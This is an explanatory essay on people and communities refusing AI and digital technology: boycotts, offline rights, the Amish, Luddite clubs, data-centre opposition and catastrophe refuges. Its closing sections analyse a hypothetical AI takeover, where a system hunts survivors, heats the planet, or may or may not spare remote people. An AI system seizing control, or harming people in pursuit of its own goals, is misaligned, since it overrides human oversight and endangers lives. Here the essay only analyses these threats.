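People who give up a technology to avoid taking part in wrongdoing may not care whether the company notices. The legal philosopher Christopher Kutz defends a similar attitude in *Complicity* (2000). He discusses the bombing of Dresden in February 1945, when more than a thousand aircraft took part in raids that started a firestorm. One crew more or less would have made hardly any difference. Kutz argues that each crew member was still accountable for the destruction, because he intentionally did his part in what they were doing together.

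On this view, an engineer who trains frontier models and believes the race to build them is wrong has a reason to resign, even if the company replaces her the next day. The case against customers is weaker. Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe doesn't share the aim of building superintelligence, and Kutz finds it harder to hold people accountable for harms they cause together without a common purpose, such as air pollution from driving. Paying for a chatbot is closer to taking part in the race than using a free one, and promoting it to friends is closer still.

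A critic can object that people who withdraw to avoid taking part in harm care more about themselves than about the possible victims. An engineer who resigns may leave the work to less careful colleagues and lose the chance to report a danger. She has to weigh that loss against what she is helping to build. The objection applies less to ordinary customers, who give up almost no influence by leaving.

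### Boycotts of AI companies

A boycott combines many individual refusals and makes them public. ponder's *Changing Our Relationship to Technology Will Require Collective Action* argues that people who avoid AI or use their phones less will need to work together.

The largest attempt so far is QuitGPT, which began in early 2026 and asked people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions. One of its complaints was that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had given $25 million to a political group that supports Trump. The campaign grew at the end of February, after OpenAI agreed to supply models for the US military's classified networks. Hours earlier, the government had broken with Anthropic, which had refused to drop its limits on using its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

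The analytics company Sensor Tower estimated that Americans uninstalled the ChatGPT app almost four times as often on 28 February as the day before. Claude rose to the top of Apple's US chart of free apps. Within days, Altman admitted that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy", and OpenAI added wording against the domestic surveillance of Americans.

The boycott probably contributed to this concession, but OpenAI's own staff had also objected. The surge in removals doesn't show how many paying customers left, or for how long. Brayden King, a sociologist who studies boycotts, has found that most have little effect on sales and that they work mainly through bad publicity. If so, people who leave publicly achieve more than people like Whitacre, who give up the means of reaching a large audience.

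QuitGPT made a demand that OpenAI could meet by changing a contract. Slowing AI development would be much harder. Many of the people who left ChatGPT went to Claude, whose developer is also competing to build frontier models, so their money still paid for that work. Customers might push companies towards better safety practices by choosing between them, but to reduce demand for AI they would have to stop using all of their products.

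### AI used on people who refuse it

A person who gives up AI cannot stop others from using it on them. Employers use software to sort job applications, banks use it to detect fraud and decide on loans, and governments use it to select people for checks. Derek Mobley, an American who says that employers using Workday's hiring software turned him down for more than 100 jobs, is suing Workday for discrimination, which it denies. In May 2025 a federal judge let him pursue his age discrimination claim on behalf of other applicants too. In the Netherlands, tax officials wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. A self-learning model had selected some of them for checks.

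Article 22 of Europe's General Data Protection Regulation offers some defence by giving people a right not to face decisions made solely by automated means if these have legal or similarly serious effects. It has exceptions, such as when a contract requires the decision or the person has agreed to it, but in these cases the person can ask for a human to review it. The right is weaker when an official formally takes the decision but nearly always accepts the software's recommendation.

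People can also reduce the data others hold about them. Panorama reports that the removal service DeleteMe charges $129 a year to ask data brokers to delete a customer's details. Its competitor Optery admits that nobody can remove everything, and brokers may collect the same details again.

These limits don't undermine Adams's reasons for giving up his smartphone, because he can avoid looking at a phone even if other people use AI. They matter more to people who hope that going offline will stop AI from affecting them.

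### What leaving costs

Rupert wondered how Whitacre could afford to leave, and asked about healthcare, an inheritance or early retirement savings. In *Maybe we should all go offline*, Mark Hurst (2026) reports that Whitacre still needs to work and has taken a job at Home Depot, a chain of hardware shops. Hurst has earned his living online since the 1990s and decided to stay online, partly because he can warn more people there. He has gone back to writing some of his letters by hand.

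Adams's arrangement has smaller drawbacks. He needs a separate satellite navigation device and an e-reader to do some of what his smartphone did, and he no longer has a good camera. He keeps a computer for email.

Giving up only AI is easier than giving up all digital technology, but people can still lose their jobs over it. Brian Armstrong, the head of the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, said in August 2025 that he had fired engineers who did not start using AI tools when told to and had no good reason. Rupert says that programmers who give up AI are betting their careers on a continued need for people who understand software.

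Workers can refuse AI more safely as a group. In 2023, Hollywood screenwriters went on strike for almost five months and won a contract that bars studios from requiring them to use AI for their writing. A single writer who made the same demand would probably have lost the work. Few programmers belong to a union, so most do not have this option yet.

### The right to live offline

*I'm Tired of Being on the Network* (Duggan, 2026) describes how difficult it is to give up a smartphone in Denmark. Duggan is expected to have separate apps for school, trains, proving his identity and official mail. He calls the smartphone a tax because he has to pay for one and can choose only which company to pay. Denmark provides some alternatives, including a small device that generates identity codes and an exemption from digital mail for people who cannot use it. These alternatives take effort to arrange,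 and companies need not offer anything similar.

Campaigners want the law to guarantee such alternatives to everyone. In June 2023, 94% of voters in the Swiss canton of Geneva approved a constitutional right to "digital integrity", which includes a right to an offline life. The canton of Neuchâtel approved a similar right in 2024, and that year the Brussels region adopted rules that require public authorities to keep alternatives to their online services, such as counters and telephone lines. The Czech organisation that translated Briones's essay has campaigned for years for a right to live offline, and the group Digitalcourage wants the German constitution to protect people against compulsory digital services. *El Manifiesto offpunk son una serie de principios* (Alvy, 2026) presents a manifesto with a similar aim, which describes being able to disconnect as an "extravagant luxury".

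The usual objection to keeping offline services is that counters, paper forms and ticket machines are expensive to maintain for a shrinking number of users, and other taxpayers or customers have to pay for them. But these users include many old, poor and disabled people who never chose to be offline. The services also help everyone else when computers fail, as when airports had to check in passengers by hand. Offices also need to be able to work without AI if society wants to be able to turn it off.

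Constitutional rights like Geneva's mainly bind public authorities, so a bank can still close its branches. A right to use paper also doesn't stop an office from scanning a handwritten benefit claim and letting an AI system assess it, so people who want a human to make the decision need the right to human review as well.

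## Communities that limit or refuse technology

Chad Whitacre acted alone when he left the software industry to become "AI Amish", whereas the Amish limit technology as a group. They are a Christian people whose churches began in Switzerland and Alsace in the 1690s, and nearly all of them now live in North America. Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026* (2026) estimates that they numbered 421,200 in June 2026, including children, 32% more than in 2017. Few outsiders join, but the population grows because families have five or more children on average and at least 85% of those children join the church as young adults. The college says that the population doubles about every 20 years, though at the growth rate since 2017 it would take about 22.

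### How the Amish decide

The Amish readily buy gas grills and power tools and do not regard technology as evil, according to Elizabethtown College's *Technology*. But they fear that some inventions would scatter the community or fill it with outside values. A family with a car, for example, can work, shop and make friends far from its neighbours, which a family with a horse cannot do. The Amish therefore judge a device more by its effect on families and the church than by how much time it saves.

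Each church district, a congregation of about 20 to 40 households, makes its own rules. Together these rules are called the Ordnung, the German word for "order", and most districts never write them down. The historian Steven Nolt, in *You hold the whole world in your hand* (2015), describes how districts change them. A new device usually goes through these steps:

1. The Amish see what it does to other people. "The Amish use us as an experiment," the researcher Jameson Wetmore said in an interview quoted by UnHerd.
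2. A few members try it, often business owners, in some situation that the Ordnung does not clearly cover.
3. Other members talk about the results informally, sometimes for years. They also consider what neighbouring districts think, because they want to stay on good terms with them.
4. Twice a year, before communion, the district reviews its Ordnung. Every baptised man and woman has an equal vote. The bishop cannot decide alone, but he can delay a question or ignore a practice that is slowly spreading.
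5. If members accept the device, they may limit who can own it, who can use it and where.
6. They can change their minds later, and may ask people who have used the device for months or years to give it up.

In practice this is less orderly than a list suggests. Members who want a change have to argue for it, but a vague rule leaves them room to experiment. For instance, a district may ban telephones in the home without saying how far from the house a telephone must be.

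Outsiders find the separate rules for owning and using technology most puzzling. *Technological Prudence* (Miller, 2024) describes an Amish farmer in Maryland who owns no car but hires a neighbour with a van to take his family to see relatives in other states. Nolt explains that the Amish want to stop technology from making people independent of one another. A man who has to ask and pay for a lift still depends on others, and he travels less than he would with his own car. The rules also vary by location, for a similar reason. They are strictest in schools and next strictest in homes, because children grow up there, while builders working far from home may use much more equipment.

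### A century of telephones

In the early 1900s many Amish families in Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, had telephones at home. Gossiping on them led to quarrels, and in 1910 the families agreed to disconnect them. But a telephone was still useful at times, so families put up shared booths at the ends of farm lanes. Business owners later moved their telephones closer to their workshops. Some still advertise a half-hour in the early morning when they will be standing next to an outdoor telephone.

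Amish builders began using mobile phones in the early 1990s, on sites that had no telephone lines yet. Supporters argued that these were business tools for use away from home, like the telephones most districts already allowed. Some communities let people use mobile phones only in their buggies, according to Prospect's *The Amish approach to AI* (2024).

After 2007 mobile phones also gave people portable access to the internet, which the Amish already banned. In 2014 an Amish businessman who had given up his own mobile phone warned a group of young people that nobody makes good choices consistently without help, and that a private screen hides a person's choices from everyone who could help.

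By 2015 Nolt had found Amish districts in three states where members had given up their mobile phones and bought a box that connects an ordinary cordless telephone to the mobile network. It carries calls but not texts, video or the internet, and it is too big to hide. The MIT Press Reader's *How the Amish Let Technology in Without Letting It Take Over* describes a similar "black-box phone", which one business owner kept in a plywood case so that building crews could take it with them. Other districts are stricter or more relaxed, and in some places mobile phones have been common for years.

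### Amish and Hasidic rules on AI

In 2026 Erik German of New York Magazine visited the Wengerds, an extended Amish family in Holmes County, Ohio. Their congregation bans smartphones and social media but allows flip phones, solar power and filtered internet access, according to the opening of his article, *Why the Amish Are Falling in Love With AI* (QOSHE, 2026). Several of the men use chatbots to write emails, review contracts and make spreadsheets. One of them called ChatGPT from his flip phone to research an excavating machine for his employer, according to Amish America's *1-800-CHATGPT*.

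Few other Amish people seem to use AI. Marcus Yoder, a historian at a local heritage centre, estimates that fewer than half of the Amish in Holmes County have internet access, and that fewer than 10% of those have tried generative AI. In a settlement of about 40,000 people, that would be fewer than 2,000, or under 5%. These figures are one man's estimate, not survey results. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found in February that 49% of American adults used chatbots.

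The Amish want to protect a way of life, so they can consistently allow a chatbot at work and ban a television at home. John Wengerd, 19, said he couldn't lie in bed asking a chatbot questions because he left it at work, according to Futurism's *The Amish Are Embracing ChatGPT*. Ethics Alarms (2026), a blog, objects that nobody can take a sect seriously if it accepts AI but rejects televisions, cars and ordinary electricity. That objection would be fair if the Amish wanted to avoid modern inventions as such.

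It is less clear that the Wengerds chose AI freely. Ian Wengerd, who owns a metalworking company with about 30 staff, said he would have to close if he had only a fax machine and voicemail. The rule keeps his home free of chatbots, but his competitors influence what he uses at work. Scholars disagree about whether Amish limits will survive digital technology, according to Anabaptist World's *Tech-savvy Amish*. One thinks social media will eventually undermine Amish values, while the communication scholar Lindsay Ems is much more optimistic.

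In February 2026, senior rabbis of the Gur Hasidim, a large strictly Orthodox Jewish group based in Israel, banned their followers from holding any "dialogue" with an AI system. The ban covers conversations for work and with automated customer service, according to Israel National News' *Gur Hasidim prohibit use of artificial intelligence*. Under supervision, followers may use some tools that only produce a result, such as an image. The rabbis warned in their letter that many people had become addicted to the company of a "non-living entity".

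The Gur rabbis wrote one rule for followers in several countries, while each Amish district decides for itself. Both groups judge AI by how it affects their own members, and their decisions to ban or permit it don't depend on whether anyone can still control it.

### Kingsnorth's two kinds of refusal

Paul Kingsnorth, an English novelist and environmentalist, recommends refusal to people who have no such community. Kirkus Reviews describes his *Against the Machine* (2025) as a polemic against consumerism, cities and the destruction of nature. By "the Machine" he means the combined power of politics, business, culture and technology. According to a review in the magazine Resurgence, he argues that people have traded "people, place, past and prayer" for the self, science, sex and the screen. In a passage that the philosopher John Gray quotes in *The prophecies of Paul Kingsnorth* (2025), he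 suggests that the political left destroys old customs and corporations then sell people replacements.

Kingsnorth, a Christian, eventually identifies the Machine with the Antichrist, according to Wayfare's *The AntiChrist Is Hiding Inside Your Smart Fridge*. In his view, then, people began to lose control long before AI, and the loss is spiritual as well as practical. Better security at AI companies would not restore what he thinks they have lost.

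He calls his remedy "technological askesis", from the Greek word for training or self-discipline. He names its two forms with terms from James C. Scott's *The Art of Not Being Governed* (2009), a history of hill peoples in Asia who avoided state rule. Chinese officials called some of these peoples "cooked" barbarians, because they accepted some imperial rule but kept their own customs, and others "raw", because they stayed outside imperial rule.

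Kingsnorth's cooked refusers stay in society but limit which technology they use. They might use a computer for work but refuse to own a smartphone or use AI. Raw refusers give up the internet for good and build a community with others who have done the same. Kingsnorth first published much of the book as online essays, so he was a cooked refuser by his own standard when he wrote it.

Reviewers have criticised both the argument and the advice. City Journal finds that his boldest claims rest on "little more than vibes", and questions whether scientific progress is as dehumanising as he says. Crisis Magazine's *Against the Machine?* complains that he offers mostly abstractions about place and prayer, and accuses him of dreaming of a future with no ties to the past. The complaint about vagueness matters in practice because a reader who resolves to resist the Machine cannot tell what or how much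 to give up, whereas an Amish builder knows whether he has broken his district's rule on telephones.

In *Against The Machine*, Perlot writes that he had told himself for years that billions of people would die if Kingsnorth got his way. This is a serious objection to a whole society abolishing industry, because modern farming and medicine keep billions of people alive. The professor in *Erewhon* had to make a similar concession about steam. But the objection hardly applies to people who decide for themselves which technologies to refuse, since nobody starves when a family gives up its smartphones.

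### Luddite clubs and offline evenings

The original Luddites were English textile workers who began breaking machines in 1811. Many worked with machinery themselves, and they attacked particular machines that employers were using to cut wages and replace skilled workers. The modern groups that use the Luddite name mostly want to regain control of their attention.

Logan Lane, a school student in Brooklyn, gave up her smartphone in 2020 and later founded the Luddite Club with some classmates. Members carry flip phones and meet in a park on Sundays to read, draw and play music. In a July 2026 survey of such groups, the Russian news site Lenta estimated the club's core at a few dozen people. In March 2026 a columnist in The Progressive, citing her daughter, a student, wrote that Luddite clubs were appearing at universities across the United States, but nobody has published a reliable count.

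The Offline Club, which began in Amsterdam, runs events where guests pay about €7 or €8 to spend a few hours without their phones. They hand over their phones at the door and read, talk or eat with strangers. The organisers report tens of thousands of participants in dozens of cities, but nobody has checked these figures independently. The format helps people who can't put their phones down by willpower alone, but they go without them only for the evening.

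Some people go further and move to an ecovillage, such as Dancing Rabbit in Missouri. Most of these communities exist for environmental reasons, and few ban the internet altogether. Residents may share a connection in a common building because they still need banks, post and government services.

### Towns that refuse data centres

A town can also refuse part of the AI industry without giving up any technology of its own. In December 2025 police arrested several people at a council meeting in Port Washington, Wisconsin, after they spoke against a $15 billion data centre for OpenAI and Oracle. Opponents of data centres often complain about electricity bills, water and noise. Front Porch Republic's *In Defense of Our Country*, an essay against AI and data centres, cites a Gallup poll in which 70% of Americans opposed building one in their community.

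Data Center Watch, which tracks this opposition, counted $98 billion worth of data centres that opponents had helped to block or delay in the second quarter of 2025. Residents use council votes, planning rules, lawsuits and elections. Unlike a Luddite club's choices, a decision in their favour also binds companies and neighbours who disagree.

A company that one town turns away can ask another. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously against bringing a large data centre into the city. The developer redesigned the project and went ahead with plans to build it outside the city limits. If each town had an independent 70% chance of refusing, a company that approached ten towns would have about a 97% chance of finding at least one that accepted.

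Local refusals can still slow AI development if enough places delay construction at once, or if they persuade a state or national government to act. But many opponents aren't trying to slow AI development, and would be satisfied if the company paid for its own power and built somewhere else.

### What a community adds

A community makes it easier for its members to refuse a technology by asking everyone to refuse it together. A student who quits a social network on her own may lose touch with her friends, but if they all quit, she can still see them. Bursztyn and colleagues measured this difference in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023), an experiment with American university students. On average, students wanted $59 to give up TikTok for four weeks while other students kept using it. But many users would have preferred that the app not exist, and on average students would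 have paid $28 to have everyone at their university, including themselves, give it up.

With shared rules, people also do not have to decide for themselves each time they are tempted, and neighbours notice if somebody breaks the rules. However, Amish churches can shun baptised members who break the rules and will not repent, and relatives may then refuse to eat with them. Rules strict enough to keep smartphones out can also be hard on people who have good reasons to want them.

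Members also help one another with the difficulties of refusal. Amish neighbours rebuild burned barns, and churches help pay large hospital bills. In 1965 Congress exempted self-employed Amish people from Social Security, the American public pension system, partly because their churches looked after the old. A programmer who loses his job because he won't use AI has no comparable support unless his family or union provides it.

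A community can also teach its children to live without the technology. Amish children leave school after the eighth grade, at about 14, and learn farming, a trade or housekeeping from adults who do the work every day. The skills therefore don't disappear when one generation retires. Whitacre can live as people did in 1980 because he is old enough to have learned some of the necessary skills, but they will be lost when he dies unless he teaches someone.

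### What communities need from outside

No Amish settlement supports itself entirely. The Old Order Amish, the largest and best-known branch, forbid members to attend high school or college or to join the military, according to Elizabethtown College's *Regulations*. They therefore rely on outsiders to train their doctors and defend their country. Amish patients who travel by buggy may be treated at hospitals where staff use AI to read their scans.

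Amish communities also need customers. Only about one in seven Amish men in and around Holmes County farmed for a living by 2019, according to WOSU (2019), because land had become expensive and small farms could not compete. One Amish-run company there ships furniture to all 50 states. Peaceful Societies (2017) quotes an Amish stallholder in Philadelphia who explained why he tolerated mobile phones: "You have to do what you have to do to stay in business". Competition can therefore change which technology a community uses even when no outsider forces it to.

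The law can force these communities to use technology. In June 2022, Mille Lacs County in Minnesota stopped accepting building permit applications on paper. Lawyers for two Amish congregations say that the county later brought paper back with a $50 fee, and that some families built homes without permits and faced fines and criminal charges. STL.News' *Minnesota Amish Fight County Over Building Rules* (2026) confirmed that the county had moved applications online, but did not confirm the fee or the details of the prosecutions. The dispute is also about building standards, so paper forms alone would not settle it. The county told CBN News that its lawyers could not comment on ongoing cases (*Amish Man Reportedly Jailed Over Electronic Permit*).

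### Kaczynski's objection to retreat

Theodore Kaczynski, whose argument about dependence on machines had troubled Bill Joy, came to reject retreat because he thought the industrial system would always encroach on it. He moved to a cabin in Montana in 1971 and learned to live partly by hunting and growing vegetables. In a 1999 prison interview, he said that in 1983 he had found a road built through his favourite wild place. He said he then stopped trying to improve his wilderness skills and decided to take revenge on the system.

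In his manifesto, he makes the general argument that a new technology often begins as optional, but society then rearranges itself around it until people have to use it. Like Briones, he uses the car as his example. Online permits in Mille Lacs County fit the pattern, as does the Danish smartphone that Duggan calls a tax.

This part of his argument is a real problem for anyone who hopes to be left in peace, but even if outsiders threaten every retreat, that does not justify killing people. His bombs killed or maimed people without protecting any wild place. The story about the road cannot explain why he began his campaign, because he had sent his first bomb five years earlier.

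The Amish have responded to the same pressure without violence. They have asked for exemptions, gone to court, moved to places with cheaper land, and given way on some points to keep others. They started 43 new settlements in North America in the year to June 2026, and no existing settlement dissolved. Outside society encroaches on them but has not absorbed them so far. They owe part of that success to the courts and legislatures of the society they limit their contact with.

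### Wisconsin v. Yoder

Their most important legal victory was about compulsory schooling. In the late 1960s, three fathers in Green County, Wisconsin, refused to send their children to school after the eighth grade, although the state required attendance until age 16. Two of the fathers were Old Order Amish and the third belonged to a related church. A court fined each of them $5. The fathers argued that high school would draw the children away from their faith and way of life.

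In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the US Supreme Court ruled for the Amish parents. It held that one or two more years of school would do little to prepare the children for Amish life, that the Amish already trained them for work, and that the state's interest did not outweigh the parents' religious freedom. The Court relied heavily on *Yoder* in *Mahmoud v. Taylor* (2025), a case about parents who wanted to withdraw their children from lessons involving certain storybooks.

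Justice William Douglas dissented in part, because the Court had considered only the parents' wishes. He wrote that a child might want to become a pianist or an astronaut, and that a child who never goes to high school may lose that chance for good. Only one of the three children had told the trial court what she wanted. The philosopher Joel Feinberg later argued that children have a "right to an open future", meaning that adults should not close off important choices before children are old enough to make them.

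A defender of the Amish can answer that every upbringing rules out some futures. Children who spend their evenings on social media lose opportunities too, and most of them will never learn to farm. Young Amish people also choose whether to be baptised, usually between 17 and 21, and at least 85% join the church. But that figure doesn't measure how free the choice is, because someone may stay because she loves the life or because she has eight years of schooling and everyone she knows is Amish.

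Parents who withdraw from technology because of AI would face the same conflict, and *Yoder* might not protect them. The Court stressed that the Amish had a religious way of life with a long history, and said that a personal or philosophical rejection of modern society, like Henry David Thoreau's, would not be enough. A secular community founded in 2026 would probably have to meet ordinary school rules, but it could also teach farming or repair work, which would leave its children with more choices than either education alone.

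### If AI were out of control elsewhere

How much such a community could keep depends on how people outside it lost control. Under gradual disempowerment, a community that limited AI could keep a good deal, because its members would still work for one another, teach their children and make their own rules. They would also know how to do things other people had forgotten, as Whitacre hopes.

The Amish might not be able to teach their manual skills quickly. The United States has about 800 people for every Amish person, and many Amish men now make furniture or run shops rather than farm. A society that needed to relearn manual skills in a hurry would also need books, tools and its own retired workers. Practised Amish teachers would still help, especially if people started learning before they had to.

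The economic position of a community that limits technology could also get worse. If AI did most paid work, fewer outsiders could afford the community's handmade tables, but it would still owe property taxes in cash. It might also have to compete for land with the owners of data centres. Courts protect religious minorities partly because governments answer to citizens, and that protection could weaken if governments no longer needed their citizens. A community could prepare by buying its land outright and producing more of what it uses, though it would still depend on outsiders for goods such as antibiotics.

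An Amish community would have very little security in an AI takeover. Its rules bind only its own members, and an AI system with its own goals would have no reason to follow them. If taking the community's land or water served those goals, the Amish could not stop it, and they would refuse to fight. They might survive if the system had no use for anything they owned, but their way of life would not be what protected them. Amish families also choose places with good soil, suitable work and relatives nearby, and most live in Ohio, Pennsylvania and Indiana, close to their customers and the rest of the population.

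## Shelters and remote refuges

Unlike the Amish, people who prepare a refuge look for a place where some people could survive a catastrophe and rebuild afterwards. This has little to do with living better or protesting against AI companies, and a good refuge might contain many computers.

### What a refuge has to achieve

In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Karim Jebari (2014) proposed isolated, self-sufficient underground refuges, occupied at all times, as a barrier against human extinction. They would mainly protect against disasters that nobody has foreseen. Jebari took the idea from engineering, where barriers such as a ship's watertight compartments work whatever has gone wrong.

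A refuge might not need many people. The economist Robin Hanson has argued that one with 100 permanent residents would greatly improve humanity's chances in several kinds of disaster. If only those 100 survived and their population grew by 1% a year, they would number eight billion in about 1,800 years.

Nick Beckstead, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, was more sceptical. According to Beckstead (2015), in *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?*, anyone who builds a refuge is betting on three things: that a global catastrophe will happen, that the people in the refuge will survive it, and that they can then help civilisation recover when survivors elsewhere could not. The chance that the refuge matters is the product of the three, each given the ones before it. With invented figures of 5%, 60% and 1%, it is

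0.05 × 0.6 × 0.01 = 0.0003, or 0.03%

A shelter can help its owner even if it does almost nothing for humanity, because a family that only wants to survive can ignore the third condition. If the catastrophe has a 5% chance of happening, and the family's chance of surviving it is 20% at home and 60% in the shelter, the shelter raises the family's overall chance of survival by 0.05 × (0.6 − 0.2), or 2 percentage points.

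Beckstead thinks the third condition usually fails, because many people already live or work in places that would serve as refuges. Switzerland has enough bunker space for its whole population. American nuclear submarines can keep crews of more than 100 underwater for over 90 days. More than 100 largely uncontacted peoples know how to live without modern infrastructure.

The second condition fails in the worst disasters. Beckstead counts runaway AI and alien invasion among these, because such powerful enemies would probably have little trouble killing any survivors. He sees more promise in a secret food store during a worldwide famine, or in a well-organised group with food and skills after a social collapse. Even then, he suspects that better protection against pandemics and nuclear war would achieve more, though he doesn't argue this in detail.

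He expects unforeseen disasters to be like the known ones, mostly too small or too large for a refuge to matter. That is a reasonable default, but weak evidence about dangers nobody has thought of.

### Islands and submarines

Later researchers looked for existing places that could serve as refuges. Turchin and Green (2019), in *Islands as refuges for surviving global catastrophes*, point out that the world has so many islands, in such varied conditions, that one of them might escape a given disaster. They match islands to different dangers and budgets, and suggest that underground bunkers and a nuclear submarine based at an island would increase the protection it offers.

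The submarine idea comes from Turchin and Green's earlier paper, *Aquatic refuges for surviving a global catastrophe* (2017), which argues that a nuclear submarine could supply energy, oxygen and fresh water for years, and perhaps food. Food would be the main problem, because today's crews eat what they bring with them.

Turchin and Green call survival "plan B", after prevention. Turchin estimates that islands would help in fewer than 1% of possible catastrophes. He still favours them because some have research stations that governments could convert for far less than the cost of building a colony on Mars.

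In 2020, Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson, two researchers in New Zealand, ranked island countries as refuges from an extreme pandemic, based on features such as remoteness, food and energy supplies, and the state of their societies. Australia came first, closely followed by New Zealand, with Iceland third. A country of several million people has doctors, engineers, factories and a government, so it meets Beckstead's third condition much better than 100 people in a bunker.

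### An engineered pandemic

AI could help someone design a virus that spreads easily and kills most of the people it infects. Distance can protect people well from a virus, but only if they also control who arrives. In 1918 the governor of American Samoa kept ships away, and nobody there died of influenza. Western Samoa, about 80 miles away, let in a ship with sick passengers and lost about a fifth of its population.

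Stored supplies help people avoid contact with others. But if a virus spread for weeks before anyone fell ill, people who fled to a shelter after hearing the news might bring it with them. Residents would need to be there before the virus started spreading, or quarantine everyone who came later.

Some germs could reach a refuge without human carriers. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal Science about mirror bacteria, which researchers might one day build from mirror images of life's usual molecules. These bacteria might evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants, and spread through soil and water, in which case a remote farm would offer little protection.

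A sealed shelter might still work. In *Isolated refuges for surviving global catastrophes*, Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra (2015) consider isolation and self-sufficiency essential to a successful refuge. The strictest version is "surface-independence", meaning the people inside need nothing from the Earth's surface. This would also protect them from dangerous survivors. It is hard to achieve because they would have to produce food without sunlight and get rid of the heat that people and machines produce underground. Baum and colleagues suggest making food chemically and piping the heat into groundwater or ice.

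### Loss of power and communications

AI developers have modelled a cyberattack that disables banks, the internet, power stations and water supplies at once, according to Life.ru's *Spiegel раскрыл, как «ИИ-князья» из Кремниевой долины готовятся к апокалипсису*, which relays a report in the German magazine Der Spiegel. Stored supplies help most in this kind of disaster. In March 2025 the European Commission advised households to keep enough for 72 hours. That would have been more than enough for the blackout in Spain and Portugal the following month, when power returned within a day.

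A long power failure is much more dangerous. After Hurricane Maria hit Puerto Rico in 2017, the last homes, many of them in remote mountain areas, waited about 11 months for electricity, and researchers estimated that nearly 3,000 more people died than usual in the first months. A remote household with a well, a wood stove and a vegetable garden can manage better than one in a city flat, but it may be far from a hospital and among the last to get power back.

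If power and trade failed for years, the surrounding country's ability to make what it needed would matter more. In 2021, Nick King and Aled Jones of Anglia Ruskin University in England compared how well countries could keep a complex society going after a global collapse. New Zealand did best, and Iceland, the United Kingdom, Ireland and the Australian island of Tasmania also did well.

### War

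AI could contribute to a nuclear war, for example by producing a false warning of attack or by making one country fear that another was about to gain an overwhelming advantage. People far from cities and military bases would probably survive the explosions. Beckstead cites a 1979 US government report that estimated an all-out nuclear war would kill 35–77% of Americans within 30 days.

Many of the survivors would then face hunger. Smoke from burning cities could block sunlight and ruin harvests around the world. Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 that more than five billion people could die after a war between the United States and Russia, mostly from famine.

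Living far from the targets would not protect anyone from failed harvests, and few households have enough food for several years. An adult would need about 0.6 kilograms of grain a day to get 2,100 kilocalories, so a family of four would need about 4.4 tonnes for five years. They would also have to keep it dry and defend it from hungry neighbours.

In a second study of this problem, Boyd and Wilson concluded that Australia, New Zealand, Iceland, the Solomon Islands and Vanuatu were the island countries most likely to survive a nuclear winter. But New Zealand imports much of its fuel and many essential machine parts, so its society could break down even if it had enough food.

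### A takeover by AI systems

Unlike a virus or a storm, an AI system that had taken over might search for survivors if it expected them to sabotage its equipment or build a rival system.

A refuge is hard to hide from a capable searcher. Satellites photograph almost all of the Earth's land every day, and a refuge also leaves traces in land registers, delivery records and its builders' memories. Wired journalists found details of Mark Zuckerberg's underground shelter in Hawaii by reading planning documents, according to Huxiu's *一边造AI，一边挖地堡，硅谷精英们在怕什么* (2026). An AI system with access to government records could find such details in seconds.

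The people in the refuge would also have to stay hidden indefinitely. If the chance of discovery were 2% a month, their chance of staying hidden for ten years would be 0.98^120, or about 9%. Stored food would let them go out less often, but it would not protect them once the system found them.

A system that altered the environment could kill people in a distant valley without having to find them. People now use energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts. Suppose machines doubled this every two years by building nuclear reactors. After 12 years they would release about 2.5 watts of heat for every square metre of the Earth's surface, roughly as much extra heating as human activity now causes through greenhouse gases. After 20 years they would release about 40 watts per square metre, enough to warm the planet by more than ten degrees.

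| Disaster | What distance does | What stored supplies do |
|---|---|---|
| Engineered pandemic | Protects people until an infected person or animal arrives | Let people avoid contact with others |
| Loss of power and communications | Gives little protection and may delay repairs | Protect people until they run out |
| Nuclear war | Protects people from explosions, but not from failed harvests | Protect people if they last for years |
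| AI that hunts survivors | May delay discovery | Give almost no protection |
| AI that makes the Earth uninhabitable | May delay the harm | Help for a while in a sealed shelter |

### Whether AI might leave remote people alone

Beckstead's comparison with alien invaders assumes an AI that is both hostile and very powerful. A weaker system might control a company or a country and still depend on human workers, power lines and chip factories. It would have little reason to spend resources on a farm hundreds of miles from anything it used. The same is true of a system whose only goal was to protect its data centres.

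Uncontacted peoples offer a partial comparison. Some have survived among far more powerful societies because they live in places outsiders rarely want and some governments now protect them. But during the Amazon rubber boom of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, traders enslaved and killed many indigenous people whose land had become valuable. People in a refuge would face the same danger if an AI system later had a use for their land, water or minerals.

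A very capable AI might also spare people because it cared about them slightly. Paul Christiano argued in an online discussion in 2023 that keeping humanity alive would take so few of such a system's resources that even a trace of concern might be enough. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, answered a similar argument in 2024 by pointing out that a billionaire doesn't give $77 to a stranger just because he would hardly miss it. Christiano's argument depends on the system having some concern for people as well as needing few resources to spare them, and nobody knows whether future systems would have that concern.

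But if they did, they would have the same reason to spare people in cities. Remoteness saves lives only if the AI is dangerous to people nearby and harmless to those far away. That is plausible for a system with limited reach or narrow aims, at least until it expands. A remote home could therefore help in some takeovers, but probably not in the kind that people who expect extinction imagine.

### The bunkers of AI developers and investors

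Some people who build or finance AI have made their own preparations. In 2016 Sam Altman told the New Yorker that he had guns, gold, potassium iodide, antibiotics, batteries, water, gas masks and land in Big Sur, California, that he could fly to. This list is better suited to an epidemic or a nuclear war than to a disaster caused by AI. Potassium iodide, for example, protects the thyroid gland from radioactive iodine. *Numerous Billionaires Preparing for End of Society* (Harrison Dupré, 2025) nevertheless presents the preparations as insurance against an AI disaster. In 2023, when Joanna Stern of the Wall Street Journal asked him about a bunker, Altman said that none of this would help if AGI went wrong.

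The journalist Karen Hao reports in her book *Empire of AI* that Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told colleagues in 2023, "We're definitely going to build a bunker before we release AGI." In her account, he thought governments would badly want the technology and its main scientists would need protection, so he was worried about people as well as AI. Huxiu notes that the bunker was only a proposal.

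Huxiu also relays a Wall Street Journal report that some early Anthropic employees considered buying land in remote parts of the United States, where they could go if AI went wrong. Zuckerberg's shelter in Hawaii, which he calls a "little shelter", covers about 465 square metres and has an escape hatch.

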